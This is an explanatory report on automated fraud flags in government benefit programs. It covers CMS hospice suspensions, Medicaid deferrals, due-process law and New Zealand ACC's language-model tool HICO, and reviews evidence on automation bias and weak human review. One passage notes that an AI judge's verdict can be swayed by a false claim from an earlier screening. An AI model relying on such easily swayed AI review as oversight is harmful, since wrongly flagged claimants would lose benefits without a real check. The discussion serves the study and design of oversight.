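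CMS is also seeking more power over who may bill Medicare. On November 16, 2026, it proposed a rule that would make it easier to deny or revoke the enrollment of suspected providers. The rule would also require private Medicare plans to report providers they suspect of fraud, according to Vaidya (2026), in *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*. None of the changes Vaidya highlights concern appeals against suspensions. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

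CMS expects that rule to save $90 billion over ten years. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that changes to audits of private Medicare plans could recover about $9 billion for each year of payments. Much of the $90 billion may therefore come from overpaid insurers, and much less from fraudulent hospices or clinics.

A separate rule lets CMS revoke a provider's certification over violations by its parent company, as LaPointe (2026) reported on November 6 in *New CMS rule ties Medicare billing privileges to owner conduct*. In July, CMS also proposed denying or revoking enrollment where too many providers crowd into a small area, according to Parsons Behle's *CMS Proposes Expansion of Medicare Enrollment and Revocation Authority*. Crowding is a good reason to inspect every hospice in a building, because it raises the probability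 that any one of them is a sham. But it doesn't show which ones are shams, and revocation usually bars a provider from Medicare for one to ten years.

### The case for suspending payments at once

Hospice care is unusually easy to fake. It happens in people's homes, where officials seldom see it, eligibility depends on a doctor's prognosis, and Medicare pays by the day. During the pandemic, CMS sped up enrollment and suspended site visits and fingerprinting, and many new hospices opened in Los Angeles County, according to LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people. Nationally, the number of hospices rose from 4,840 in 2019 to 6,706 in 2024.

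Some of the new businesses were shams. A California man pleaded guilty in a scheme that used other people's identities to open hospices and billed Medicare for care that nobody provided. In April 2026, federal authorities arrested eight people over alleged frauds of more than $50 million, some of which involved sham hospices. In the Anaheim case, recruiters allegedly offered free services and monthly cash to get people who were not dying to enroll.

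Hospice fraud can also harm patients directly. Hospice patients give up treatment aimed at a cure, so if a criminal enrolls a healthy woman without her knowledge, Medicare may refuse to pay for her ordinary care. AP's *California and the federal government battle over hospice fraud* (2026) reported that victims had lost coverage and care. An agency that weighs only the stolen money against the harm of a wrongful suspension will underestimate the harm of letting a fraud continue.

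The suspended agencies were receiving about $27 million a week, so giving them a month's warning would have cost about $115 million in further payments. If half of that went to fraudsters, Medicare would have lost about $58 million, much of it probably for good, because a sham hospice may own little besides a license and a bank account, and a warning gives its owner time to empty the account. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, has also said fraudsters often move to other states when enforcement tightens, according to Morgan Lewis' *CMS Trains Its Program Integrity Sights on Texas Hospices* (2026).

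Even groups that represent hospices accept much of this argument. In LeadingAge's *In Fight Against Fraud, Leading National Organizations Urge CMS to Take Action*, four associations described "a serious fraud crisis" concentrated in and around Los Angeles County. They asked the government to target the fraud carefully and said the overwhelming majority of providers were honest.

### How many suspensions were wrong?

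There is no published count of how many of the suspensions CMS has lifted or upheld. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could require CMS to report whether it had suspended any hospices unduly. The $70 million is the amount withheld, so it does not measure confirmed fraud.

Earlier checks give a rough idea of how common fraud might be. In 2023, CMS visited more than 7,000 hospices nationwide and considered action against nearly 400, or about 6%. That July it also began reviewing new hospices' claims before payment in Arizona, California, Nevada and Texas. By December 2025, 817 hospices had undergone this review, and by April 2026 CMS had revoked the enrollment of more than 200, roughly a quarter. Delfin reported that Oz claimed "at least half" of the hospices in Los Angeles were frauds.

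These figures measure different things, and CMS can revoke enrollment for reasons other than fraud, such as failing to report a change. But the figures give a range of base rates to try. Suppose a high live discharge rate is ten times as common at fraudulent hospices as at honest ones.

| Share of hospices that are fraudulent | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 6%, as in the national site visits | 39% |
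| 25%, as in the review of new hospices | 77% |
| 50%, as Oz claimed for Los Angeles | 91% |

With those assumptions, about 70 of the 773 suspended hospices would be honest if Oz is right, and about 180 if a quarter of hospices in Los Angeles are fraudulent. The tenfold ratio is only an illustration, and CMS may have had other evidence against many of them. A rule that works in Los Angeles could suspend more honest hospices for each fraudulent one in places with less fraud. Oz named Texas as a growing concern in April, and Hendershot Cowart, a law firm seeking clients there, claims that a live discharge rate alone often triggers a suspension.

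Loving Hands said that, with its payments suspended, it was using private money to pay its staff and keep caring for patients. It also said that when it tried to transfer patients, some hospices refused them for fear of attracting scrutiny. CAHSAH's *Capitol Corner* (2026) reported that some hospices had received no formal notice of their suspension, and that others had received payments Medicare later took back. The association held a session for nearly 150 providers and found widespread confusion about how to answer the contractor's letters.

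All of these accounts come from people with something to gain. Loving Hands published its claims in a press release while fighting the suspension, and CAHSAH represents providers. Law firms that defend hospices wrote many of the detailed public accounts of the campaign, often as advice to potential clients. One such article, National Law Review's *Hospice Medicare Suspension or Medicaid Suspension* (2026), asserts that suspensions are unwarranted in "far too many cases". Nelson, who has represented health care providers for decades, writes that his inbox is full of honest providers caught up in the crackdown. Outsiders can check what the lawyers say about the regulation, but not whether their clients are innocent. CMS has the records that could settle that question, though it also has an interest in presenting its suspensions as successful.

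*In LA County, hospice fraud warning signs persist* (Schrank, November 2026) analyzed thousands of public records and still found high live discharge rates and hospices clustered in buildings without signage. Many fraudulent hospices may have survived the crackdown, or the warning signs may also be common among honest ones. Medical records and patient interviews could show which explanation is right, but more billing data probably could not.

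### Withholding money from whole states

The administration has also withheld money from state governments. States run Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and the federal government pays part of the cost. In a *deferral*, CMS holds back some of the federal share while it reviews a state's spending. In February 2026, CMS announced a $259.5 million deferral for Minnesota, according to MedLearn's *CRUSH and the New Era of Real-Time Program Integrity Oversight*. In July, it deferred more than $1 billion for California and Minnesota, Nelson reports.

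The administration describes the deferrals as a way to prevent fraud before more money is lost. Minnesota had suffered real frauds, including the Feeding Our Future scheme, which stole nearly $250 million meant for feeding children. A state may also do too little to stop false claims when it pays them with federal money, and the threat of losing that money gives it a reason to act.

Democrats think states are being singled out for partisan reasons. At a House hearing in June, they argued that the threats to withhold or defer Medicaid money had been aimed only at states led by Democrats (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *State Medicaid directors defend program integrity as Dems cry foul*). In announcing the task force, the White House said there was strong reason to suspect weaknesses like Minnesota's in California, Illinois, New York, Maine and Colorado, all with Democratic governors. Vance later singled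 out New York and Hawaii for scrutiny, according to the law firm King & Spalding. California's defenders can also point out that the state had acted on its own, freezing new hospice licenses and revoking more than 280.

The administration replies that its campaign covers the whole country, and its actions against individual providers support that. CMS stopped enrolling new hospices nationwide in May and has placed Texas, Georgia and Ohio, which have Republican governors, under closer oversight. Ohio's governor has also ordered immediate payment suspensions for "high-risk" Medicaid providers, the law firm Vorys reports. But scrutiny of hospices in Texas does not address the Democrats' objection, which concerns Medicaid money withheld from state governments.

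Nelson, whose clients are affected by the response, thinks both explanations are partly true, because the fraud is real and political advantage makes the response faster and broader. That is plausible, but he offers it as his impression. CMS could test this more fairly by publishing the measure it uses to choose states and applying it to all fifty. Comparing states matters because the White House announcement cited an error rate of nearly 9% in food stamp spending as part of its case against Minnesota, even though the national rate is higher, at 10.62%.

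A deferral is also much less targeted than suspending a hospice. Evidence that some Minnesota providers cheated is weak evidence about the other claims the money would have covered. A state can borrow or use its reserves for a while, but if it cuts services instead, the cuts will hurt patients and honest providers whom nobody has accused of wrongdoing.

### Must the government hold a hearing first?

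The US Constitution, like Michigan's, requires due process when the government takes a person's property. Two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s established how much process the government must provide before it stops someone's benefits.

Before *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City let welfare recipients object in writing before it ended their payments, but offered a full hearing only afterward. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, and that recipients were entitled to appear in person, question the witnesses against them and have an impartial official decide. It reasoned that an eligible family cut off by mistake would have nothing to live on while it waited, and would find it harder to contest the decision while looking for food and shelter.

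Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court decided that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before a hearing. He had been able to respond in writing, could have a hearing later and would receive back pay if he won. The Court thought that disability benefits were less essential than welfare because they do not depend on financial need, and that doctors' reports made a written process fairly reliable. In dissent, Justice Brennan pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and that his family had to sleep in one bed.

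Under *Mathews*, courts weigh three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure together with the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. This test is close to the cost threshold for acting on a flag, but it usefully adds the question of whether a cheap extra step would prevent many of the mistakes.

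The private interest differs a good deal between a family on benefits and a company that bills Medicare.

| | Family on benefits | Hospice billing Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| What the money pays for | Food and rent | Wages, medicine and the owners' profit |
| Cost of one more month if the fraud is real | Often a few hundred dollars | About $146,000 for an average suspended agency |
| Ability to disappear | Usually low | High for a sham, low for a hospice with staff and patients |
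| Ability to fight back | Few records and often no lawyer | Medical records and usually a lawyer |
| Others who may be hurt | Children | Dying patients and employees |

Faster action is generally easier to justify against companies. But a small hospice with real patients may have only a few weeks' cash, and its patients have little time to wait for a mistake to be corrected. The law gives those patients weak protection. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the action affected them only indirectly.

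The middle part of the test matters most for the hospices. Before CMS stopped the money, an investigator could visit the address, read ten medical files and call ten patients or their families. Finding an empty office would expose a company that exists only on paper, and the files and calls would help identify a hospice that had enrolled healthy people. CMS visited more than 7,000 hospices in 2023, so it could presumably have visited these 773. However, a criminal might notice the investigation and move his money.

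CMS can reduce that danger by reviewing claims before it pays them. It already does this for new hospices in several states, where it asks for records to support each claim. A sham hospice would have to forge medical records to get paid, while an honest one would still be paid, though later and with more paperwork. The review takes staff time, and reviewers may miss a good forgery, but it is a better first response to a high live discharge rate than immediately suspending all payments.

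Immediate suspension is justified when the evidence is specific to the hospice and hard to explain innocently. Examples are an address with no hospice, bills for visits to patients who had already died, or several patients who say they never enrolled. An 85% live discharge rate among hundreds of patients would also justify a brief hold while investigators visited, but a somewhat above-average rate at a hospice with 20 patients would not.

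A family's payments should rarely stop before the family has had a real chance to respond. One more month of benefits usually costs little compared with an eviction. An exception might be a claim filed in a current prisoner's name, as happened in California.

### Making a wrong suspension less harmful

An agency can also make a suspension easier to justify by limiting the harm to providers who turn out to be honest. Medicare's rules already allow CMS to withhold only part of a provider's payments. CMS could keep paying for patients whose illness and care an investigator had confirmed, and withhold the rest. This would work better than withholding half of every payment, because a sham provider with no nurses to pay could still profit from the other half.

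A short time limit can justify suspending payments on much weaker evidence. If a wrongful six-month suspension does four times as much harm as a missed fraud, the threshold for acting is an 80% probability of fraud, as before. A 20-day suspension that did a ninth as much harm would lower the threshold to about 31%. The difference in harm may be larger in practice, because a business that can survive three weeks without income may not survive six months. The limit works only if investigators use the time, so payments should restart automatically unless they have found new evidence.

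Providers also need to be able to appeal to someone who did not order the suspension. Without a full trial, an independent official could decide within ten days whether the hospice is operating, whether its patients exist and whether the data behind the flag are correct. To respond, the hospice must know its own rate, the rate CMS compared it with and the patients involved. CMS could keep the exact threshold secret, since a dishonest operator who knew it could hold on to a few patients to stay just below it.

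Hardship payments protect people who can't wait even ten days. Foley & Lardner thinks CMS may sometimes release money to a provider in extreme need, for example to meet its payroll. An agency could also keep paying a family enough for food and rent, and recover the money if it later proved fraud. The agency would lose some money to fraudsters, but the loss would be limited and the agency could estimate it in advance.

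Hospice patients need separate protection because their hospice may not win its appeal until after they have died. Before stopping payments, CMS could arrange for another hospice to take the patients and promise that accepting them would not count against that hospice. Loving Hands' account suggests that without such a promise, even a hospice willing to transfer its patients may have nowhere to send them.

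## Does human review catch the false flags?

Agencies that use automated flags often promise that a person will make the final decision. Reviewers catch many false flags but accept some, and agencies rarely measure how many they accept. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a public insurer, has staff review every claim its AI tool flags, but it can't yet say how many of those claims it suspended.

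### How the ACC tool works

ACC pays weekly compensation to people who can't work because of an injury. In October 2025, it began testing a tool called HICO ("Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes") to find claims that ACC could suspend. HICO doesn't look for fraud. A claimant may stop qualifying because her sprain has healed, or because something other than the injury now keeps her off work.

*ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) describes internal documents released to the public broadcaster RNZ. The tool, HICO, runs on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. It reads medical notes, scan results, letters from health providers and transcripts of case managers' conversations with claimants. In the trial, it labeled each claim "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess". A "suspend" label created a high-priority task for a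 case manager, who could refer the claim to a clinical advisor. Staff had 72 hours to review it.

ACC tried three versions of the model. The first flagged roughly 80% for potential suspension, and staff then found false positives among the flags. The 80% is probably the share of screened claims that were flagged, because Bradley describes the final version, which flagged about half of them, in similar terms. If so, it isn't an error rate. The article doesn't give the number of flags that staff rejected.

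The trial covered people with bruises, sprains and strains who had received weekly compensation for between 70 and 365 days. Since June 2026, ACC has used HICO on similar injuries after 50 days of payments, and it has flagged more than 2,100 claims.

ACC at first gave no outcomes for those claims. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reported that Michael Frampton, ACC's deputy chief executive, said on December 2 that half of them had led to no change. In the other half, ACC had increased, modified or suspended the person's entitlements, but Frampton couldn't say how often it had done each.

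HICO can't explain much of the recent surge in suspension letters. ACC sent 26,305 of them in 2024, 54,139 in 2025 and 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. Even if every claim changed since June had ended in suspension, that would be about 1,050 people, or 1.5% of the 2026 letters. Frampton said ACC had recently begun sending the letter when a claimant's medical certificate expired. Warren Forster, a lawyer who researches ACC, told RNZ that thousands of people might not know AI had played a part in their suspension. On Frampton's figures, that estimate is also too high, unless the trial led to many suspensions.

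ACC's comparison of the 2,100 flags with the more than two million claims it receives each year is also misleading, because HICO could never have screened most of those claims. The number of claims HICO screened would be a better denominator.

### What does the rise from 15% to 23.5% show?

When staff reviewed claims without HICO, clinical advisors recommended suspending about 15% of them. With HICO, they recommended suspending 23.5%. ACC took this as evidence that HICO was much better than staff at finding claims to suspend.

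That may be right, since a model that reads every page of a file could detect details a busy case manager misses. But the figure could be the same even if HICO were no better than staff at choosing claims. Suppose 15 of every 100 reviewed claims should be suspended, with or without the tool, and advisors always recognize them, but a "suspend" flag also leads advisors to recommend suspending one in ten of the other 85. They would then recommend 23.5 suspensions for every 100 reviews, and more than a third of them would be wrong.

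The wording of the referrals could have pushed staff in that direction. ACC told staff who referred a claim to ask "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which presupposes that the incapacity is unrelated. The prepared question for the clinical advisor, whether clinical information supported the view that the covered injury was causing the symptoms, was more neutral. The leading question was therefore more likely to bias the case manager than the advisor, unless the advisor also relied on the case manager's answer.

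A bigger problem is that ACC wanted the trial to raise the percentage of decisions to suspend, so a wrong suspension counted as a success. ACC also wanted advisors to take some action on a larger share of claims, but none of HICO's three labels was for people who needed more treatment, a group Forster thought the technology could help identify.

More than three-quarters of the reviews with HICO ended without a recommendation to suspend, so advisors did not simply approve the flags. This shows that the review stopped many unsuitable suspensions, but not how many it let through.

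### A blind test

ACC could test whether HICO flags better claims to review or its alerts merely influence reviewers. It would run HICO on a set of old claims and divide the flagged ones at random into two groups. Advisors would see the alert with each claim in one group and only the ordinary file for each claim in the other. They would also review claims that staff had chosen without HICO. The question, deadline and priority would be the same for every file.

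| | Flagged by HICO, alert shown | Flagged by HICO, alert hidden | Chosen by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected suspensions if HICO chooses better claims | 23.5% | 23.5% | 15% |
| Expected suspensions if the alert sways advisors | 23.5% | 15% | 15% |

If advisors recommended suspending 19% of the claims with hidden alerts, both explanations would be partly right. With about 340 claims in each group, ACC would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 15% and 23.5%. HICO flags about that many claims in a month.

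The test would not show whether the advisors were right. For that, ACC would need specialists to assess a random sample of the claims without knowing what HICO or the advisors had concluded. The claims would be old, so nobody would lose money during the experiment.

A trial in Colorado shows why the comparison has to be made under the same conditions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a language model that drafted follow-up questions for officials deciding unemployment claims. Eight officials worked through past claims, alternating weeks with and without the tool. Six quality reviewers compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

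The reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to those in the old files by 54% to 31%, and judged the rest equal. But they also preferred the questions officials wrote during the trial without AI to the old ones, by 56% to 26%. They found no clear difference in quality between questions from officials who had the tool and questions from those who didn't. The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily have been chance.

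A comparison with the old files alone would have made the tool look like a clear improvement. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the officials in the trial may have been unusually skilled, may have had more time, or may have taken more care because they were in an experiment. If ACC's 15% came from ordinary reviews and its 23.5% from a closely watched trial with a 72-hour deadline, a similar difference in conditions could explain part of the increase.

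### Do officials defer to a computer?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. Researchers in the Netherlands looked for it in three experiments where people judged teachers' performance. Each participant saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

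The first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, found no sign that people followed the algorithm more readily than the expert. In the second, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, found neither pattern. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

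These results don't show that officials will catch a wrong flag. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so a person who wrongly believed both would show no automation bias. An official who did the same could still wrongly end a claimant's benefit.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured mistakes more directly by giving participants AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and US Army cadets at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems the AI fails to mention.

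Language-model advice had a much larger effect on caseworkers in Los Angeles. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 of them on 45 difficult questions about food assistance. The caseworkers worked for nonprofit groups that help people apply, so they did not decide claims. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers selected these suggestions in advance from language-model output so that they could control how many were wrong.

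Caseworkers without the chatbot got 49% of the answers right, and those with it averaged about 70%. But on the questions used to study wrong suggestions, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy from 38% to about 20%. The drop was largest on easy questions, where caseworkers usually did well by themselves but a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two-thirds.

The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They followed about 70% of the suggestions regardless of the chatbot's quality, so they also ignored much good advice. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65% of the hardest questions correctly.

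Reviewers' familiarity with the task seems to explain some of the disagreement between studies of automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job.

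Snow interviewed front-line officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that they rarely deferred to algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool's output with their own judgment, and the next most common response was to ignore it. But interviews are weak evidence about mistakes that officials don't notice, since the Los Angeles caseworkers would presumably also have said they used their own judgment.

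The evidence doesn't support a single rate at which people accept wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. An agency has to test its own reviewers to know how well they perform.

### Can human review make a bad tool look acceptable?

Green (2021) argues that governments should stop treating human oversight as the main protection against faulty algorithms. In his view, people generally can't do what oversight policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security. They also let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. If a family wrongly loses its benefit, the agency can blame the official who approved the flag, and the vendor can say its product only made a suggestion.

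He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

ACC shows why he is worried. Its risk assessment warned that staff might rely on HICO too much and that ACC had not clearly explained to them how it used the tool. ACC still answered public criticism by stressing that people make all the decisions. It also redacted the model's instructions to prevent "improper gain or improper advantage", so outsiders can't see HICO's criteria for suspension.

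One reply to Green is that imperfect reviewers can still prevent a lot of harm. Michigan, for example, later reversed a much smaller share of the fraud findings that involved an investigator than of those the computer made alone. The studies of experts doing familiar work also suggest that he is too pessimistic about what people can do. Democratic approval is not a reliable safeguard either, since the Dutch parliament passed the harsh legislation behind the childcare scandal.

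But these replies show only that human review can help. Green is right that an agency should have to produce evidence that its own review helps before it relies on that review.

### What makes a review real?

Reviewers have to be very good to make up for a weak flag. The imaginary system from earlier flagged 9,000 fraudsters and 49,500 innocent people. If reviewers cleared 80% of the innocent people and mistakenly cleared 5% of the fraudsters, 8,550 fraudsters and 9,900 innocent people would remain, so most of the people still under suspicion would be innocent. To reach a precision of 80%, the reviewers would have to clear about 96% of the innocent people.

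At five minutes a file, about three full-time officials could review all 58,500 flagged cases in a year, but they could do little more than read the flag, so the agency would in effect be trusting the system. At an hour a file, the agency would need about 35 officials.

*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* describes how officials can keep their formal authority while their review becomes superficial. It proposes that heavy workloads, advice that arrives too early and summaries that leave out too much cause this. The test was a simulation of welfare decisions with language models in place of officials. It is a reason to look for the problem in real offices, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

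A reviewer also needs evidence that the system didn't use. If she only reads the wage record that produced the flag, she will probably repeat the system's mistake, however careful she is. HMRC's payroll check provided this kind of new evidence. For an ACC claim, an advisor would learn more from a new examination or a call to the claimant's doctor than from reading the notes again.

A second AI system may not be an independent reviewer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Telling the judge to ignore claims from the earlier screening could also remove helpful corrections.

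The reviewer should reach a provisional view before she sees the flag, because research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that this reduces over-reliance on AI advice. The same research found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but are helpful when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. A reviewer can quickly check an explanation that points to a particular payslip, but has little to check if it describes a general pattern of suspicious behavior.

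The reviewer must also be able to dismiss a flag without asking permission. If dismissing a flag requires a written justification and a manager's signature, but accepting it takes one click, a tired official will accept doubtful flags. Targets for suspensions have the same effect. Expertise matters too. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), lists it among the requirements for the person overseeing a system. For example, a dispute over an injury may need a doctor, and a wage discrepancy may need someone who understands payroll records.

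Agencies should mix unflagged cases into the reviewers' work without identifying them. Reviewers then can't assume that every file contains a problem, and the agency learns what the system misses. DWP already does part of this when it sends requests for benefit advances to caseworkers. An agency could also add old cases whose correct outcome it knows, including innocent ones with a false flag attached. The share of these falsely flagged cases that reviewers clear directly measures how well the review catches false flags.

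Finally, the agency should track how many decisions it later overturns, separately for flagged and unflagged cases. According to NEWS WIRE's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026), an AI-written article based on RNZ's reporting, Forster said that most of the clients he had represented after recent suspensions had overturned the decision with medical evidence, although this could take months. But people who hire a lawyer probably have stronger cases than most, and ACC suspends many claims that HICO never flagged. Comparing the two groups would show ACC whether suspensions that follow a HICO flag are overturned more often than others. ACC would also need to recheck a random sample of unchallenged suspensions, since many people may have been too ill or discouraged to challenge theirs.

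### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision significantly affects them. Stopping a family's benefit would normally count as a significant effect. But a government can pass a law that allows such automated decisions if the law includes suitable safeguards.

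The word "solely" creates another gap, because an agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each result. Green criticizes such restrictions for this reason. Under European regulators' guidance, token approval is not enough, and the official must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "automated decision" broadly in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

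The same reasoning could apply to a fraud flag that officials almost always follow, though how it applies to public benefits is less certain because the case involved a private company and a loan. The Dutch court left a similar question open about SyRI's risk reports. An agency whose reviewers reject three-quarters of the flags would have a much better defense.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. The agency must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If such a system profiles individuals, these duties apply even when it only prepares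 cases for an official.

The EU AI Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for benefit systems until as late as December 2, 2027. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post that draws on Green, objects that Article 14 assumes human oversight works. The objection is fair, since a trained reviewer who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong flag. An agency could answer the objection by publishing the results of a blind test.

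Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general restriction on solely automated decisions that the country had inherited from the GDPR. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive information such as health records, so a British agency would have less freedom to automate decisions about disability benefits than about wage discrepancies.

British law treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. That should prevent an agency from counting an official who approves everything as human involvement. People affected by a significant automated decision must be able to learn about it, respond, contest it and have a person intervene. But that intervention can come after the decision, when the claimant's payments may already have stopped.

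## How should an AI analyst report a suspected fraud?

An AI analyst should report how many of its flags investigators confirmed in a random check, how many cases are still open and which innocent explanations it has tested. It should not substitute its own stated confidence for that check, and it should leave decisions about guilt to people with the authority to make them. Intelligence analysts, forensic scientists and auditors already work under similar rules, although none of those rules fits fraud flags perfectly.

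### How intelligence analysts separate likelihood from confidence

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the warning, recalled in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant a chance of about 65%. An official who read the warning had assumed a much lower chance. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what probability they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

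The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now defines such words in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive requires analysts to use this scale or a matching set of synonyms.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
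| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes likelihood from *confidence*, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. Suppose two fraud units each report that 40% of their flags are correct. One checked a random sample of 1,000 flags, and the other asked a few investigators for their impressions. The likelihood is the same, but the first estimate deserves far more confidence. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because a reader could easily take "high confidence that fraud is likely" to mean that fraud is almost certain.

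Analysts must also separate information from assumptions, assess other plausible explanations and, where appropriate, identify what new evidence would change their judgment. Under the directive, they must not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An AI analyst that wrote "this may or may not be fraud" on every file would break that rule.

The scale is too coarse for rare fraud. "Almost no chance" covers 1% to 5%, which in a program with 100,000 accounts could mean anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000 fraudsters. According to the National Intelligence University, there was also no common basis for setting confidence levels. The quality of the sources always counted most, but the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the risk of deception counted only sometimes. Senior readers were also confused when likelihood and confidence appeared together. An AI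 analyst should therefore give the reason for its confidence, such as a random check of 1,000 flags, instead of a label such as "high".

### What forensic scientists leave to the court

A forensic scientist might find that fibers on a suspect's coat match a victim's sweater. Under European guidelines, she should report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the match is if the two people met than if they didn't. According to NIST, the US standards agency, she assesses the value of her findings without giving an opinion on which account is true. The court weighs the match with other evidence, which she may not have seen. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that the institute has worked this way since 2010, and that examiners usually express the ratio in words such as "much more probable".

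An AI analyst could report that a shared bank account is 40 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones, without calling anyone a fraudster. But *The logical structure of expert evidence in court* (2024) points out that such a ratio depends on the alternative being considered. Suppose 40% of fraudulent claims and 1% of honest claims share a bank account with another claim, which gives the ratio of 40. Among honest claimants who live with relatives on the same benefit, 20% might share an account. For a claimant with such relatives, the ratio would then be 2, and an analyst who reported 40 would be comparing her with the wrong group.

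The statisticians Steven Lund and Hari Iyer have argued that a likelihood ratio reflects the expert's own assumptions, so a court shouldn't simply adopt it. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, replied that nobody expects courts to accept an expert's ratio without examining it. Both arguments support showing where the number came from. *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), a review of research on how people understand these ratios, concluded that existing studies do not establish how best to present them.

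A fraud unit also needs to know roughly how many of its flags are right, which the forensic method leaves out. The unit has to decide how to treat thousands of flagged accounts, while a court decides one case at a time. Unlike a forensic scientist, the unit can usually estimate how many flags are right by investigating some of them.

### When does an auditor call something a finding?

International auditing standards require auditors to look for fraud risk factors, such as a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit. A risk factor is a reason to look harder. Under the standards, even auditors who suspect fraud leave it to others to determine whether fraud occurred in the legal sense.

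US government auditors build a finding from four elements: the rule that applied, what happened, why it happened and what effect it had. They should also relate the problems they found to the number of cases they examined, and limit their conclusions if the results don't apply to the rest. By this standard, an automated flag is at most a hint about what happened. Robodebt's debt notices had a rule and an effect, but they used an averaged income in place of facts about what happened.

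The four elements don't include a probability, which is a serious gap when the evidence is incomplete.

### How do readers understand uncertainty?

Like Kent's colleagues, people in general differ widely in how they interpret words such as "likely", according to the review of earlier research in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). A table like ODNI's helps only readers who consult it, so an AI analyst should put the numerical probability in the sentence.

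Officials may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust them. Van der Bles and her colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a number from an official report, such as an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. One group saw only the estimate, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

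| | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number (out of 7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically clear difference to trust in the number or in the writers, while the vague caveat reduced both. In a second experiment, the caveat reduced only trust in the number.

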